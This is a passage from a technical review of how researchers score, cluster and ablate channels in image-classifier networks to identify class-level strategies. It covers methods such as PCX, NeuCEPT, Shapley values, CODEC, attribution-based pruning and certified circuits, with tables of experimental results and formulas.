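Two of their tests help show whether the clusters are real. For *stability*, they computed five prototypes on different subsets of a class's images, matched them up and measured their cosine similarity. For *coverage*, they treated eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, as known strategies and measured how often the prototypes assigned held-out images to the right class. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over layers, for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order.

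| Channel score | Stability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 91.7, 90.6, 96.1 | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 |
| Activation times gradient | 91.8, 90.7, 84.1 | 56.2, 66.3, 50.8 |
| LRP, composite rule | 98.1, 99.0, 99.0 | 42.3, 56.5, 50.2 |
| Maximum activation | 99.3, 99.2, 99.1 | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 |

High stability is weak evidence of distinct strategies. Maximum activation has the highest stability in all three networks, but its prototypes are also the closest to uniform across channels. Such prototypes have a high cosine similarity whether or not the class has real clusters.

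The coverage results are more informative about noise. Dreyer and colleagues warn that the basic LRP rule, which is close to activation times gradient in ReLU networks, can be noisy in very deep networks. The composite rule reduces this noise by using only positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Coverage fell under the composite rule, so some of the extra variation under the basic rule was probably real. Removing only noise should have made the known groups easier to separate.

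Coverage may still overstate how well PCX finds strategies within a class. If the researchers explained each image's own class, as they do elsewhere in the paper, the relevance scores for different animals came from different logits, which alone would help separate the groups. The white and brown hens in a single class share one logit, so their scores can't be separated this way.

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to apply PCX to networks that outline or locate objects. It used drone images of a flooded valley. The ten prototypes fitted for a network that outlines floodwater included one for wide flooded plains and one for flooded streets. For a car detector, four prototypes corresponded to white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars.

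The blurry cars made up 11 per cent of the training examples, and their prototype had a cosine similarity of −0.98 with the average over all cars. The channel scores for these images are therefore close to the average with its signs reversed. Heydari and colleagues attribute this to poor data quality. Another possible cause is that LRP scores add up to the output they explain. If the detector's raw score for a blurry car is negative, the same strategy can produce channel scores with all their signs reversed.

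### Neurons that separate a class's mechanisms

*NeuCEPT* looks for the neurons that distinguish a class's strategies, which it calls mechanisms. A high average attribution is a poor guide to these neurons. The output neuron for "goldfish" is an extreme case, because it is active on every image the network classifies as a goldfish and so can't distinguish images of one fish from images of a shoal.

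The method instead selects neurons by *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It works through the layers to find the smallest sets of neurons that carry the available information about the output, then clusters the images by these neurons' activations. Besides the goldfish neuron described earlier, it found one that separates photographs of a single bee from those dominated by flowers.

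Neither neuron was among the most active for its class. But the comparison used activations as a stand-in for attributions, so it doesn't show that averaged attributions would have missed these neurons. A neuron that adds a lot to the logit on half the images can still have a high mean attribution.

The researchers also tested the method on networks in which they had tried to plant several mechanisms. They trained a small network to recognise the ten digits, then retrained it to distinguish only even from odd. If it still processed each digit separately, the "even" class should have five mechanisms. They measured how mixed the original digits were within each cluster, on a scale where 0 bits means each cluster contains only one digit and about 2.3 bits means the clusters carry no information about the digit. For the even digits, the mixing was lowest when they asked for five clusters. The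 clusters also matched the digits better than in a network trained only to distinguish even from odd. In a larger network that sorted photographs into animals and objects, the right number of clusters was less clear.

This is good evidence that the method can recover known groups. It doesn't prove that the retrained network used a different mechanism for each digit, because the network may have kept information about the digits that it no longer needed.

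An application to chest X-rays adds a check of the clusters that doesn't depend on how the images look. CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia, was right in 60.6 per cent of the cases where it predicted the disease, but this figure was only 36.7 per cent in one cluster of 150 images and 91.3 per cent in another of 180. Random groups of this size would usually be within about 8 percentage points of the overall figure, so noise alone is unlikely to explain these clusters.

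### Prevalence, reliability and a map of strategies

Fel and colleagues also connect strategies to accuracy. Their concepts are weighted combinations of channels in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. They approximate each image's activations as a sum of concepts in non-negative amounts, then use integrated gradients to score each concept's importance on each image.

A concept's *prevalence* reflects how often it is the most important concept in an image, which is a top-$K$ count with $K=1$, applied to concepts instead of channels. Its *reliability* is the network's accuracy on the images where that concept is the most important. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the top concept on 90 per cent of the images. When the top concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right on only 40 per cent of the images.

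Overall accuracy is the average of the reliabilities, weighted by prevalence, so it can hide a rare strategy that often fails. If a concept is the most important on 5 per cent of a class's images and has a reliability of 40 per cent, these errors lower the class's accuracy by only 3 percentage points.

The paper combines the two measures in a *strategic cluster graph*. Each point is an image, coloured by its top concept, and images with similar concept scores are close together. The graph for "espresso" has regions for foam, latte art, transparent cups, cup handles and the coffee itself. The graph can also help explain errors. The network mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

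Noisy gradients can't explain these differences, because the gradient at this last layer is the same for every image. The boundaries between strategies are less certain, because an image gets a single colour even if its top two concepts score 3.1 and 3.0. UMAP, which arranges the points in two dimensions, can also make gradual variation look like separate clusters.

### Circuits from a single image

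All these methods need many images from a class, but Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from a single image. They select the channels whose activation on that image is in the top 1 per cent across the whole dataset, and trace a separate circuit forward from each one. To extend a circuit, they set a channel to zero and measure how much the activation of each channel in the next layer falls. They add a next-layer channel if its activation falls sharply and the two channels share enough of the images that activate them most strongly.

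In a ResNet-50, the method found 17 circuits for a photograph of a scoreboard, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. It found 11 for a photograph of a window screen. In tests on 100 images, removing the channels in an image's circuits lowered the logit by 8.6 on average across four networks, while removing the same number of random channels lowered it by 2.4.

These circuits describe the image more than the class. Channels are chosen as starting points by their activation, regardless of their effect on the scoreboard logit. A scoreboard photographed indoors would presumably have no circuit for the sky. Kwon and colleagues can also search for circuits shared by several images, but their examples, such as a radiating pattern common to daisies and peacocks, come from different classes. Running the same search on many scoreboard images would show which of the 17 circuits recur within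 the class.

### What does a mean over two strategies describe?

Suppose a network recognises ice bears in two ways, depending on whether the bear is on land or in the water. Three channels have these scores:

| Channel | On land (70% of images) | In water (30% of images) | Class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Face | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |

No photograph has the mean score of 4.2 for the snow channel. Ranking the channels by their means gives the right order for bears on land and the reverse order for bears in the water. With equal numbers of both kinds of photograph, the means would be 3, 2 and 2.5, and their order would match neither strategy. The ranking therefore depends on the share of photographs that show bears in the water, as well as on the network. A single photograph can show at most the strategy that applies to it, not how common that strategy is.

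A class mean is meant to describe average effects, and it can do this correctly however many strategies there are. If each score equals the fall in the logit when the channel is removed, as in a final linear layer, removing the snow channel lowers the logit by exactly 4.2 on average. In earlier layers, the accuracy of this figure depends on how well the individual scores predict the effects of removal.

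A test by Dreyer and colleagues partly supports the reply. They removed channels in the order given by the prototype nearest to each image and measured the fall in the logit. With one prototype, this order comes from the class mean. Using more prototypes gave no significant improvement over the removal of all the channels, but it did better when only the top 10 per cent were removed. Strategy averages were therefore better than the class mean at identifying the few channels that mattered most on an image.

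The reply also doesn't hold for accuracy. Suppose the ice bear logit is 5 higher than the next-highest logit on every image, and removing a channel leaves the other logits unchanged. Removing the snow channel lowers the ice bear logit by 6 on the land photographs, which make up 70 per cent of the class, so the network misclassifies all of them. Removing a channel that adds 4.2 to the ice bear logit on every image has the same average effect but causes no errors.

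## Do the high-scoring channels matter when they are removed?

If a channel has a high score for a class, removing it should change how the network handles that class. Researchers usually test this by choosing the highest-scoring channels, altering the network, and measuring its accuracy on photographs of that class and of others. In *ablation*, they remove the chosen channels and leave the rest. If accuracy on Labradors, for example, falls sharply while accuracy on other classes does not, the network needed those channels for Labradors in particular. In *preservation*, they keep the chosen channels and remove all the others in the layer. If the network still recognises Labradors, the chosen channels were enough.

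As in the pathway transfer tests, a network could pass the preservation test by labelling every picture "Labrador". *Balanced accuracy* reveals this by averaging the share of Labradors and the share of other pictures that the network classifies correctly. A network that labels every picture "Labrador" gets 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

The class-specific paths of Yu and colleagues average 93.8 per cent on this measure, with similar results for all ten classes, even though keeping less than a tenth of the channels could make accuracy collapse. The experiment only tests what happens when a path is kept, so it doesn't show whether the network could recognise cats without the cat path. The ranking uses the size of the gradient but ignores its sign, so a path can include channels that lower the class's logit.

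### What takes a removed channel's place

Removing a channel means replacing its activations with values that don't depend on the image. Zero is the most common choice, and the channel's average over many images is another. In a final layer with pooling and a linear layer, replacing channel $k$'s average activation with $r_k$ lowers the logit by

$$w_{ck}\,\big(\bar a_k(x)-r_k\big)$$

A fur channel might have weight 1 for "Labrador retriever" and an average activation of 3 on Labradors and 2.5 on all images. Setting the channel to zero lowers the Labrador logit on Labrador images by 3 on average, which is the channel's average contribution. Setting it to 2.5 lowers the logit by only 0.5 on average, the difference between the two activations. The second test is closer to measuring selectivity, so a ranking by average contribution can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

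In earlier layers, zero can also be an abnormal value. If a channel is always active on real photographs, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they never received in training, and the resulting errors can make the channel look more important than it is. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) therefore uses the channel's mean instead, which preserves the average signal passed to the next layer.

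Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead search for the constant that gives the network the lowest loss. No other replacement that ignores the input gives a lower loss. If replacing a channel with zero raises the loss by 0.5 and the best constant raises it by 0.2, they attribute the extra 0.3 to *spoofing*, meaning that the zero misleads later layers. In a class-level test, one would have to choose the constant using images of all classes, because using Labradors alone could favour a value that signals "Labrador" on every picture.

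### Channels that cover for each other

Removing channels one at a time can miss redundancy. In the earlier example, either the ear channel or the fur channel was enough to keep the output at its ceiling of 1, so removing just one of them changed nothing. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) suggests that relying on single-unit ablation could explain why studies of selective units disagree.

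Ghorbani and Zou deal with redundancy by averaging a channel's effect over many partly disabled networks. If $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the channels in $S$ work normally, channel $i$ gets the Shapley value

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ channels. Adding the ear channel raises the output by 1 when the fur channel is absent and by 0 when it is present, so each channel gets 0.5. Exact values require every subset, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of removal and concentrate on the channels that might be among the most important.

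They applied this to the 17,216 channels of Inception-v3, measuring performance by overall accuracy. Removing the top 10 channels lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random channels had no effect. These channels matter to the network as a whole, but the same method can use accuracy on a single class. Because the values are additive, a channel's value for the class would be exactly the mean of its values for the individual images, so the signed mean is the right way to aggregate these scores.

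*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* compares removing weights individually and together. A weight, which the paper calls a "neuron", is a single number in a channel's filter, so it is a much smaller unit than a channel. The paper ranks weights once by absolute size and once by how much accuracy falls when each one is set to zero. On CIFAR-10, the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by just over 25 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent expected from unrelated rankings.

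But removing the largest tenth of the weights all at once cut the accuracy of two ResNets on CIFAR-10 to about 10 per cent, which is chance level. Accuracy did not recover after 20 rounds of retraining with those weights held at zero, whereas retraining restored it when any other tenth was removed. Most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1 per cent.

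The low overlap is partly a measurement problem. Setting one weight to zero in a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, and a noisy ranking can't closely match any other. The study also measures overall accuracy rather than accuracy on a class, so it provides little direct evidence about class scores. Results for whole channels can differ. In the scene classifier of Zhou and colleagues, the sum of a channel's absolute weights predicted well how much removing the channel hurt accuracy, both overall and for the worst-affected class.

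### Small groups of channels in scene classifiers

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that removing highly class-selective units hurt overall accuracy no more than removing other units. Zhou and colleagues later showed that such units can still be vital to particular classes. Besides the bed channel, they found a waterfall channel whose removal lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points. With 365 equally common classes, that loss alone lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

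For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel made at least one class drop by over 10 points. The largest of 365 drops will sometimes be large by chance, but chance should produce equally large gains, and the gains were slight. The classes that dropped most also matched what the channel responded to. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found some units that matter to specific classes, some that matter to most classes, and some that matter to none.

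A channel's selectivity only partly predicts which class is damaged most when the channel is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the channel's selectivity for every class, then tested it on other networks. It was right for 38 per cent of channels, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected from guessing. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its largest class drop as relatively weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Many highly selective units were unimportant even to individual classes.

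The effect of removing one channel also depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues trained the network with dropout, which randomly switched off half of the layer's channels at each step, removing any single channel did much less damage to the class it affected most. Dropout had spread information about each class over more channels. A channel whose removal has little effect may therefore still support a class, along with many other channels.

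To study groups, the researchers removed channels greedily, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on the class. Removing five channels this way lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels made a negligible difference. The search is a demanding standard for attribution scores because it measures the damage directly, whereas the scores are used to identify damaging channels without removing any.

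Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran both ablation and preservation tests. They ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier by how much removing each one lowered balanced accuracy on a class. They computed the ranking on training images and tested groups of channels on held-out images. The table shows the results for "ski resort", in per cent.

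| Channels removed | Balanced accuracy, ski resort | Accuracy, all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Removing the top 20 channels for ski resorts brought balanced accuracy on that class close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing and barely affected the other classes. Keeping only those 20 preserved most of the accuracy on ski resorts but almost none on the other classes. Removing only four channels, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered balanced accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0 per cent. Over all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 channels left an average balanced accuracy of 53.0 per cent, and keeping only the top 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

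These results are strong evidence that many classes depend on a small group of channels. The channel rankings were tested on held-out images, so they don't work only on the images used to make them, and a network that accepted every image would not score well on balanced accuracy. But Bau and colleagues had to try removing each channel on many images of the class to find the groups, and they did not test whether attribution scores would have found the same ones.

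### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues did compare attribution scores with ablation. For a unit $y$, a picture $x$ and a black baseline $x'$, the conductance described earlier is

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels and $F$ is the output being explained. Adding up a channel's units gives its conductance on one image, and adding up over images gives a score for a set of images, such as a class.

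Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the first kind of score by ablation. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they set the ten GoogLeNet channels with the highest conductance to zero, one at a time. They then compared the scores with the resulting drops in the predicted class's logit, and repeated the procedure for three other measures. One was internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path but doesn't multiply it by the change in activation.

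To test class scores, they instead added up each channel's scores over about 30 images per class, picked a few high-scoring channels, and trained a new linear classifier on those channels to distinguish five classes. The table combines the two tests. Accuracies are percentages averaged over four sets of classes, and guessing would give 20%.

| Score | Correlation with fall in logit | Accuracy, 5 channels | Accuracy, 20 channels |
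|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9 | 87.8 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 | 56.9 | 84.4 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5 | 72.5 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5 | 60.5 |

Activation multiplied by gradient best predicts the effect of removing a single channel, but Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this partly an artefact of the test, because removing one channel from an otherwise intact network is much like taking a gradient. Activation alone hardly predicts the effect at all, which is a reason for caution about class scores that count the most active channels, as Summit's do.

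On average, removing 3.7 of the network's 5,484 channels together was enough to change the predicted class of an image, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten channels with the highest internal influence changed the prediction on just five images.

All this ablation evidence comes from removing channels on the same image used to choose them. The class-level test shows that high-conductance channels carry information about their class on new images, but it relies on a new classifier, which can use information that the original network ignores. Dhamdhere and colleagues did not test how removing a class's top channels affects the network's accuracy on that class.

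### Learning importance from random removals

*CHIP* builds ablation into the class score itself. The method switches random subsets of a layer's channels off, records the network's prediction for each class, and fits a linear model to the results. For class $c$, it finds the weights $v_c$ that minimise

$$\frac12\sum_n h(d_n)\sum_s f_c(x_s)\,\big[v_c\cdot z_{s,n}-g_c(x_s,d_n)\big]^2+\lambda\lVert v_c\rVert_1$$

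Here $d_n$ lists which channels are on, $z_{s,n}$ contains their average activations on image $x_s$, and $g_c$ is the altered network's prediction. The factor $h(d_n)$ counts networks with few channels missing more heavily, and $f_c(x_s)$ does the same for images that the intact network assigns to the class. The last term pushes most of the weights to zero, leaving a small set of important channels. The VGG-16 experiment used about 1.3 million training images and 100 random removals per image.

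The method can detect redundancy because it turns off many channels at once. If the model is fitted to the four on-off combinations of the ear and fur channels, with the combinations weighted equally and no penalty, it gives each channel a weight of 2/3. Removing the channels one at a time would give both a score of zero.

The weights apply to the whole class and measure the effect per unit of activation, so, like the final-layer weights $w_{ck}$, they don't rank channels by average contribution.

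The paper tests the weights by using them to draw heatmaps that locate objects in images. The location was wrong for 51.5 per cent of ImageNet validation images, compared with 56.5 per cent for Grad-CAM, which computes its channel weights separately for each image. This is some evidence that weights learned from a whole class work on individual images. But the methods also differ in how they compute the weights, and a better heatmap doesn't show that removing the channels with the largest weights would impair the model's recognition of the class.

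### Contribution modes in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues scored channels by attribution, grouped them, and tested the groups on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method, CODEC (contribution decomposition), starts with a table for each layer they studied, giving every channel's integrated-gradients score on each of the 50,000 validation images.

A *sparse autoencoder* then looks for groups of channels that tend to contribute together. This is a small neural network that approximates each image's contributions, $c$, as a combination of a few learned patterns:

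$$c\approx Dz,\qquad \text{minimising } \lVert c-Dz\rVert^2$$

Each column of $D$ is a pattern, or *mode*, with one non-negative weight per channel. The vector $z$ measures how strongly each mode is present on the image, and a threshold sets its small values to zero. The researchers used three times as many modes as channels and analysed only positive contributions. The approximation accounted for about 85 per cent of the variance, averaged over layers.

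A class can have several modes, which a class mean would blend together. In the earlier ice bear example, one mode might combine the snow and face channels and another the water and face channels. For pandas, the pattern in the best-matching mode was related to the class's average contributions but far from identical to them (correlation 0.6).

Melander and colleagues trained the autoencoder without class labels, then correlated each mode's strength over the 50,000 images with whether the image belonged to a given class. A mode scores high only if it is present on many of the class's images and on few others, so this selection favours selectivity as well as contribution. The modes tracked classes better than single channels did and, in intermediate layers, better than modes that the same method found in activations.

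For each class, the researchers took the most correlated mode and removed or kept its highest-weighted channels. In the "black widow" example, which used the top two modes, removing 2 per cent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, eliminating the target class took fewer channels with contribution modes than with activation modes. Removal became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks, which suggests that class-specific groups form around that depth.

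They also tested a broader category by adding together all the modes that had a correlation above 0.2 with dogs in general. Removing the combined mode's channels from late layers stopped the network from recognising dogs, again with little effect on other classes. Some of the channels that matter for Labradors therefore probably matter for many breeds. The main experiment compares each target with a randomly chosen class, which is seldom closely related to it. The experiment therefore shows that removing the black widow channels has little effect on most classes, but not whether it affects other spiders.

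The ablation results are good evidence that grouped contributions identify channels a class needs. The preservation results are weaker evidence. Networks that kept only a class's channels were accurate on that class alone, but Melander and colleagues don't report the false positive rate, so the networks may simply have favoured that class.

The modes were also tested on the same 50,000 images they were derived from, with only 50 per class, so the results may be somewhat weaker on new photographs. The comparison with activation modes does not show whether the autoencoder improves on a simple class average. Removing the channels with the highest mean contribution would have tested that.

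On ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, the effects were weaker. Melander and colleagues treated each hidden dimension as a channel and summed its contributions over the image patches. They tested the output, feed-forward network and attention layer of each block. Removing contribution modes found in the block outputs damaged their target classes more than random other classes, especially late in the network. The effect was smaller in the feed-forward networks and smallest in the attention layers.

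Part of the reason is that the architecture is somewhat redundant. Each block adds its results to a running total that also carries information from earlier blocks, so removing an entire feed-forward or attention layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10 per cent. Melander and colleagues also point out that a transformer may not organise its hidden dimensions like the channels of a convolutional network, so summing over patches may be the wrong way to score them.

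The transformer also had a class score that clearly failed the ablation test. In the outputs of its later blocks, activation modes followed the classes more closely than contribution modes did. But removing the channels of a class's activation mode hurt performance on other classes more than on the class itself. A group of channels can therefore be an excellent indicator that a picture shows a Labrador without helping the network classify it as one.

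### Choosing channels on one image and removing them across the class

The experiments so far support using scores built from many images to identify channels that matter for a class. In scene classifiers and ResNet-50, removing small groups of channels chosen by such scores impaired recognition of one class and spared most others. Removal experiments, such as those by Dhamdhere and colleagues, support single-image scores for the image that produced them. Most studies have not tested whether these scores also identify channels that matter for the class, for example by choosing channels on one photograph of a Labrador and removing them on all other Labrador photographs. Even the pathway transfer tests and the pruning test on vision transformers used neurons chosen from many images.

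*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) describes a similar ablation design, which ranks channels on a reference image and applies that ranking to the rest of the image's class. But Shu sends each channel's activations back through the network to produce a picture, then ranks channels by how much of that picture's energy falls in a chosen region. A channel can have high energy on the dog and still lower the Labrador logit, so this design doesn't test attribution scores.

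A direct test would take the 20 highest-scoring channels from one image, remove them, and measure the drop in accuracy on the class's other images, $D_{\text{one}}$. Repeating this with many starting images would give an average. For comparison, one would remove the top 20 channels by class score, computed on separate images, and 20 random channels. The share of the class score's effect that a single image captures is then

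$$T=\frac{D_{\text{one}}-D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{class}}-D_{\text{random}}}$$

If accuracy drops by 26 points when the removed channels are chosen from a single image, 50 when they are chosen by class score, and 2 when they are chosen at random, $T$ is 0.5. That average could arise in two ways. Removing each image's channels might lower accuracy moderately across the class, or it might lower accuracy sharply on photographs that share the image's strategy and have little effect on the rest. For example, removing channels chosen from a photograph of an ice bear on land could make the network fail on ice bears on land without lowering its accuracy on those in the water, so the results should include the drop for each subgroup.

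The overlap between two images' top channels can't replace this test. If a class depends mainly on one channel, as "waterfall" seems to, two sets of 20 channels that share only that one have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.03. Removing either set would still take away most of the model's ability to recognize the class.

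## How many images does a stable class ranking need?

An average over several images is usually a better guide to a class than one image, because the class means $\mu_k$ stay the same while the deviations and the noise partly cancel. If the images are independent draws from the class, averaging $n$ of them divides the variances of the deviations and the noise by $n$. With those smaller variances, the earlier formula for repeatability, $R$, becomes

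$$R_n=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+(\sigma_\delta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)/n}=\frac{nR}{1+(n-1)R}$$

This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions. $R_n$ is the expected correlation between averages from two separate sets of $n$ images. As with single images, the correlation with the class mean is the square root:

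$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\bar s_k,\,\mu_k\big)\approx\sqrt{\frac{nR}{1+(n-1)R}}$$

The table gives this correlation for three illustrative values of $R$.

| $R$ | 1 image | 10 images | 50 images | Images needed for about 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 176 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |

When $R$ is 0.2, going from one image to ten raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.85, and the next forty add only 0.11. The formula assumes that the images are a random sample, so ten photographs of the same Labrador on the same beach provide less information than ten independent ones.

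### Channels with nearly equal means

Even when the correlation is close to 1, the order of many channels can remain uncertain. Suppose two channels' class means differ by $d$, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $s$ across images. To have a 95 per cent chance of putting them in the right order, one needs about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.64\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

images. With $s=3$ and $d=1$, that is about 24 images. With $d=0.1$ it is about 2,400, nearly twice as many as ImageNet has for a typical class. Swapping two such similar channels hardly affects a description of the class, but it can decide which of them appears in a list of the top ten.

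Averaging over more images also doesn't make the mean more typical of individual images. In the ice bear example, the snow channel's score on any one image never equals its mean score, no matter how many images are averaged.

### Pruning with a few reference images

Some evidence on small numbers of images comes from *pruning*, which removes a network's least important parts so that it takes fewer resources to run. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, rank channels or neurons by their total LRP relevance on a few reference inputs. They start each input's relevance at 1 instead of at its logit, so that inputs the network is confident about don't dominate the total.

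The researchers first tested this on small networks that sort points in a plane into two or four classes. Each network had 3,000 hidden neurons. They scored the neurons on between 1 and 200 new points per class, removed the 1,000 with the lowest scores, and repeated this 50 times with different points. The table shows the accuracy after removal, in per cent, on three sets of points called moon, circle and multi. The Taylor score is based on activation times gradient.

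| Points per class | LRP: moon, circle, multi | Taylor: moon, circle, multi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0, 70.2, 63.0 | 79.8, 68.4, 34.3 |
| 5 | 99.9, 99.9, 91.9 | 84.7, 87.2, 77.3 |
| 100 | 99.9, 100.0, 91.3 | 94.8, 97.0, 84.8 |
| No pruning | 99.9, 100.0, 95.0 | 99.9, 100.0, 95.0 |

One data point per class was too few for either score. Five were enough for LRP, but the Taylor score was still improving at 100, so the number needed depends heavily on the attribution method. Yeom and colleagues attribute the difference to gradients jumping when a ReLU switches on or off.

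The selected neurons show the same pattern. With ten points per class, the 250 highest-scoring neurons from two random draws overlapped by 93 to 94 per cent under LRP, but only 46 to 51 per cent under the Taylor score. LRP's top 250 from one point per class overlapped with its top 250 from ten by about 70 per cent on the two-class problems and only 16 per cent on the four-class problem. Two random sets would overlap by about 8 per cent.

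The paper also reports that LRP's rankings from different draws had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.15, and concludes that the order varies locally while the important sets stay the same. This correlation is hard to reconcile with the overlap between draws. The lowest 250 neurons also overlapped by 79 to 95 per cent, and this much agreement at both ends would give a correlation of nearly 0.4 even if the order in between were random. The researchers may have calculated the correlation differently, for example from lists of neuron numbers instead of ranks.

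Ten images per class also worked well on ImageNet, whose photographs are much more complex than points in a plane. Yeom and colleagues pruned networks to recognise three randomly chosen classes, without retraining them. Accuracy with LRP was up to 52 percentage points higher than with the Taylor score in ResNet-50, and up to 10 points higher in VGG-16. In a test on cats and dogs, again with ten images of each, accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent during pruning, apart from a temporary drop in two of 20 runs on VGG-16.

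Passing these tests is easier than finding a stable ranking. The network only has to distinguish two or three classes, and many different sets of surviving channels might be good enough. And because pruning removes the lowest-scoring channels, it doesn't test whether the top ones are in the right order.

The number of examples needed also varies by task. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) pruned the language model T5 using as few as ten labelled examples. Ten were enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. For judging whether a sentence answers a question, 1,000 were needed to match the full dataset, although using ten lost little accuracy.

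A ranking can also work well on average but poorly for one class. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs*, pruned networks for two ImageNet classes at a time, using 30 reference images of each. With existing LRP methods, accuracy on one class often collapsed until the network labeled every image as the other class. They explain that when accuracy on a class falls, the network sends back less relevance for that class, so its channels score lower and are pruned next, which lowers its accuracy further.

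Yasui and colleagues therefore check the accuracy of each class on the reference images after every step. If the harmonic mean of the accuracies falls, they remove fewer channels at a time, and eventually test up to ten low-scoring channels to find the one whose removal does the least harm. For VGG-16, accuracy averaged over the course of pruning was 86.4 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent for the method of Yeom and colleagues. More reference images improved the results further, but with 60 to 90 per cent of the channels removed, ten images per class with these checks gave better results than 30 without them.

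### *Certified Circuits*

Another approach is to ask which channels would still be selected if the images were slightly different. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this question for 3,840 channels at the outputs of four blocks of ResNet-101, using 50 images for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Their baseline scores the channels on all 50 images and keeps the highest-scoring fraction in each layer. They call the selected channels a circuit.

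The certified version repeats the selection 1,000 times. Each time, it deletes each image with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20, and selects channels using the rest. It then counts how often each channel was selected. It includes a channel if the counts show that more than 95 per cent of all such random deletions would lead to its selection, and excludes it if they show that fewer than 5 per cent would. Otherwise it *abstains*, which also leaves the channel out of the circuit. A statistical test accounts for the limited number of runs and the large number of channels, and keeps the chance of even one wrong decision below 0.1 per cent.

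The random deletions make a guarantee possible. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 images. The method deletes that image in 60 per cent of runs, and in those runs the replacement makes no difference. The share of runs that select a channel can therefore change by at most 40 percentage points. If it was above 95 per cent, it stays above 55 per cent, which is still a majority. The same reasoning applies to adding or removing an image.

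More generally, let $p$ be the probability of deleting an image and $\tau$ the share of runs required for inclusion. If $r$ images change, a run deletes all of them with probability $p^r$. The majority is safe as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge 0.5$, so the largest number of changes the guarantee can cover is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

With $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, $r$ is 1.

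The guarantee holds for any single change, even replacing an image of a crocodile with one of a bus. The paper claims that the certified circuit stays the same, but its proof shows only that a majority of runs would still select each included channel. If the share of runs selecting a channel fell from 96 to 60 per cent, the method would abstain on the new set of images and drop the channel. The guarantee also doesn't extend to a fresh sample of 50 images or show that the selected channels matter to the class.

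To test that, Anani and colleagues set all the other channels to zero and measured accuracy on images with the class's label. They tried many circuit sizes and reported the one with the highest accuracy on each dataset. The table gives accuracy and the share of channels kept, both in per cent. All the circuits come from ordinary ImageNet images.

| Test images | Accuracy: full network | Accuracy: baseline | Accuracy: certified | Size: baseline | Size: certified |
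|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 | 70 | 34 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7 | 60 | 94 | 40 | 34 |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings, poses and weather) | 20 | 73 | 93 | 40 | 27 |
| ImageNet-C (blurred images) | 57 | 72 | 92 | 70 | 42 |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81 | 93 | 98 | 70 | 42 |

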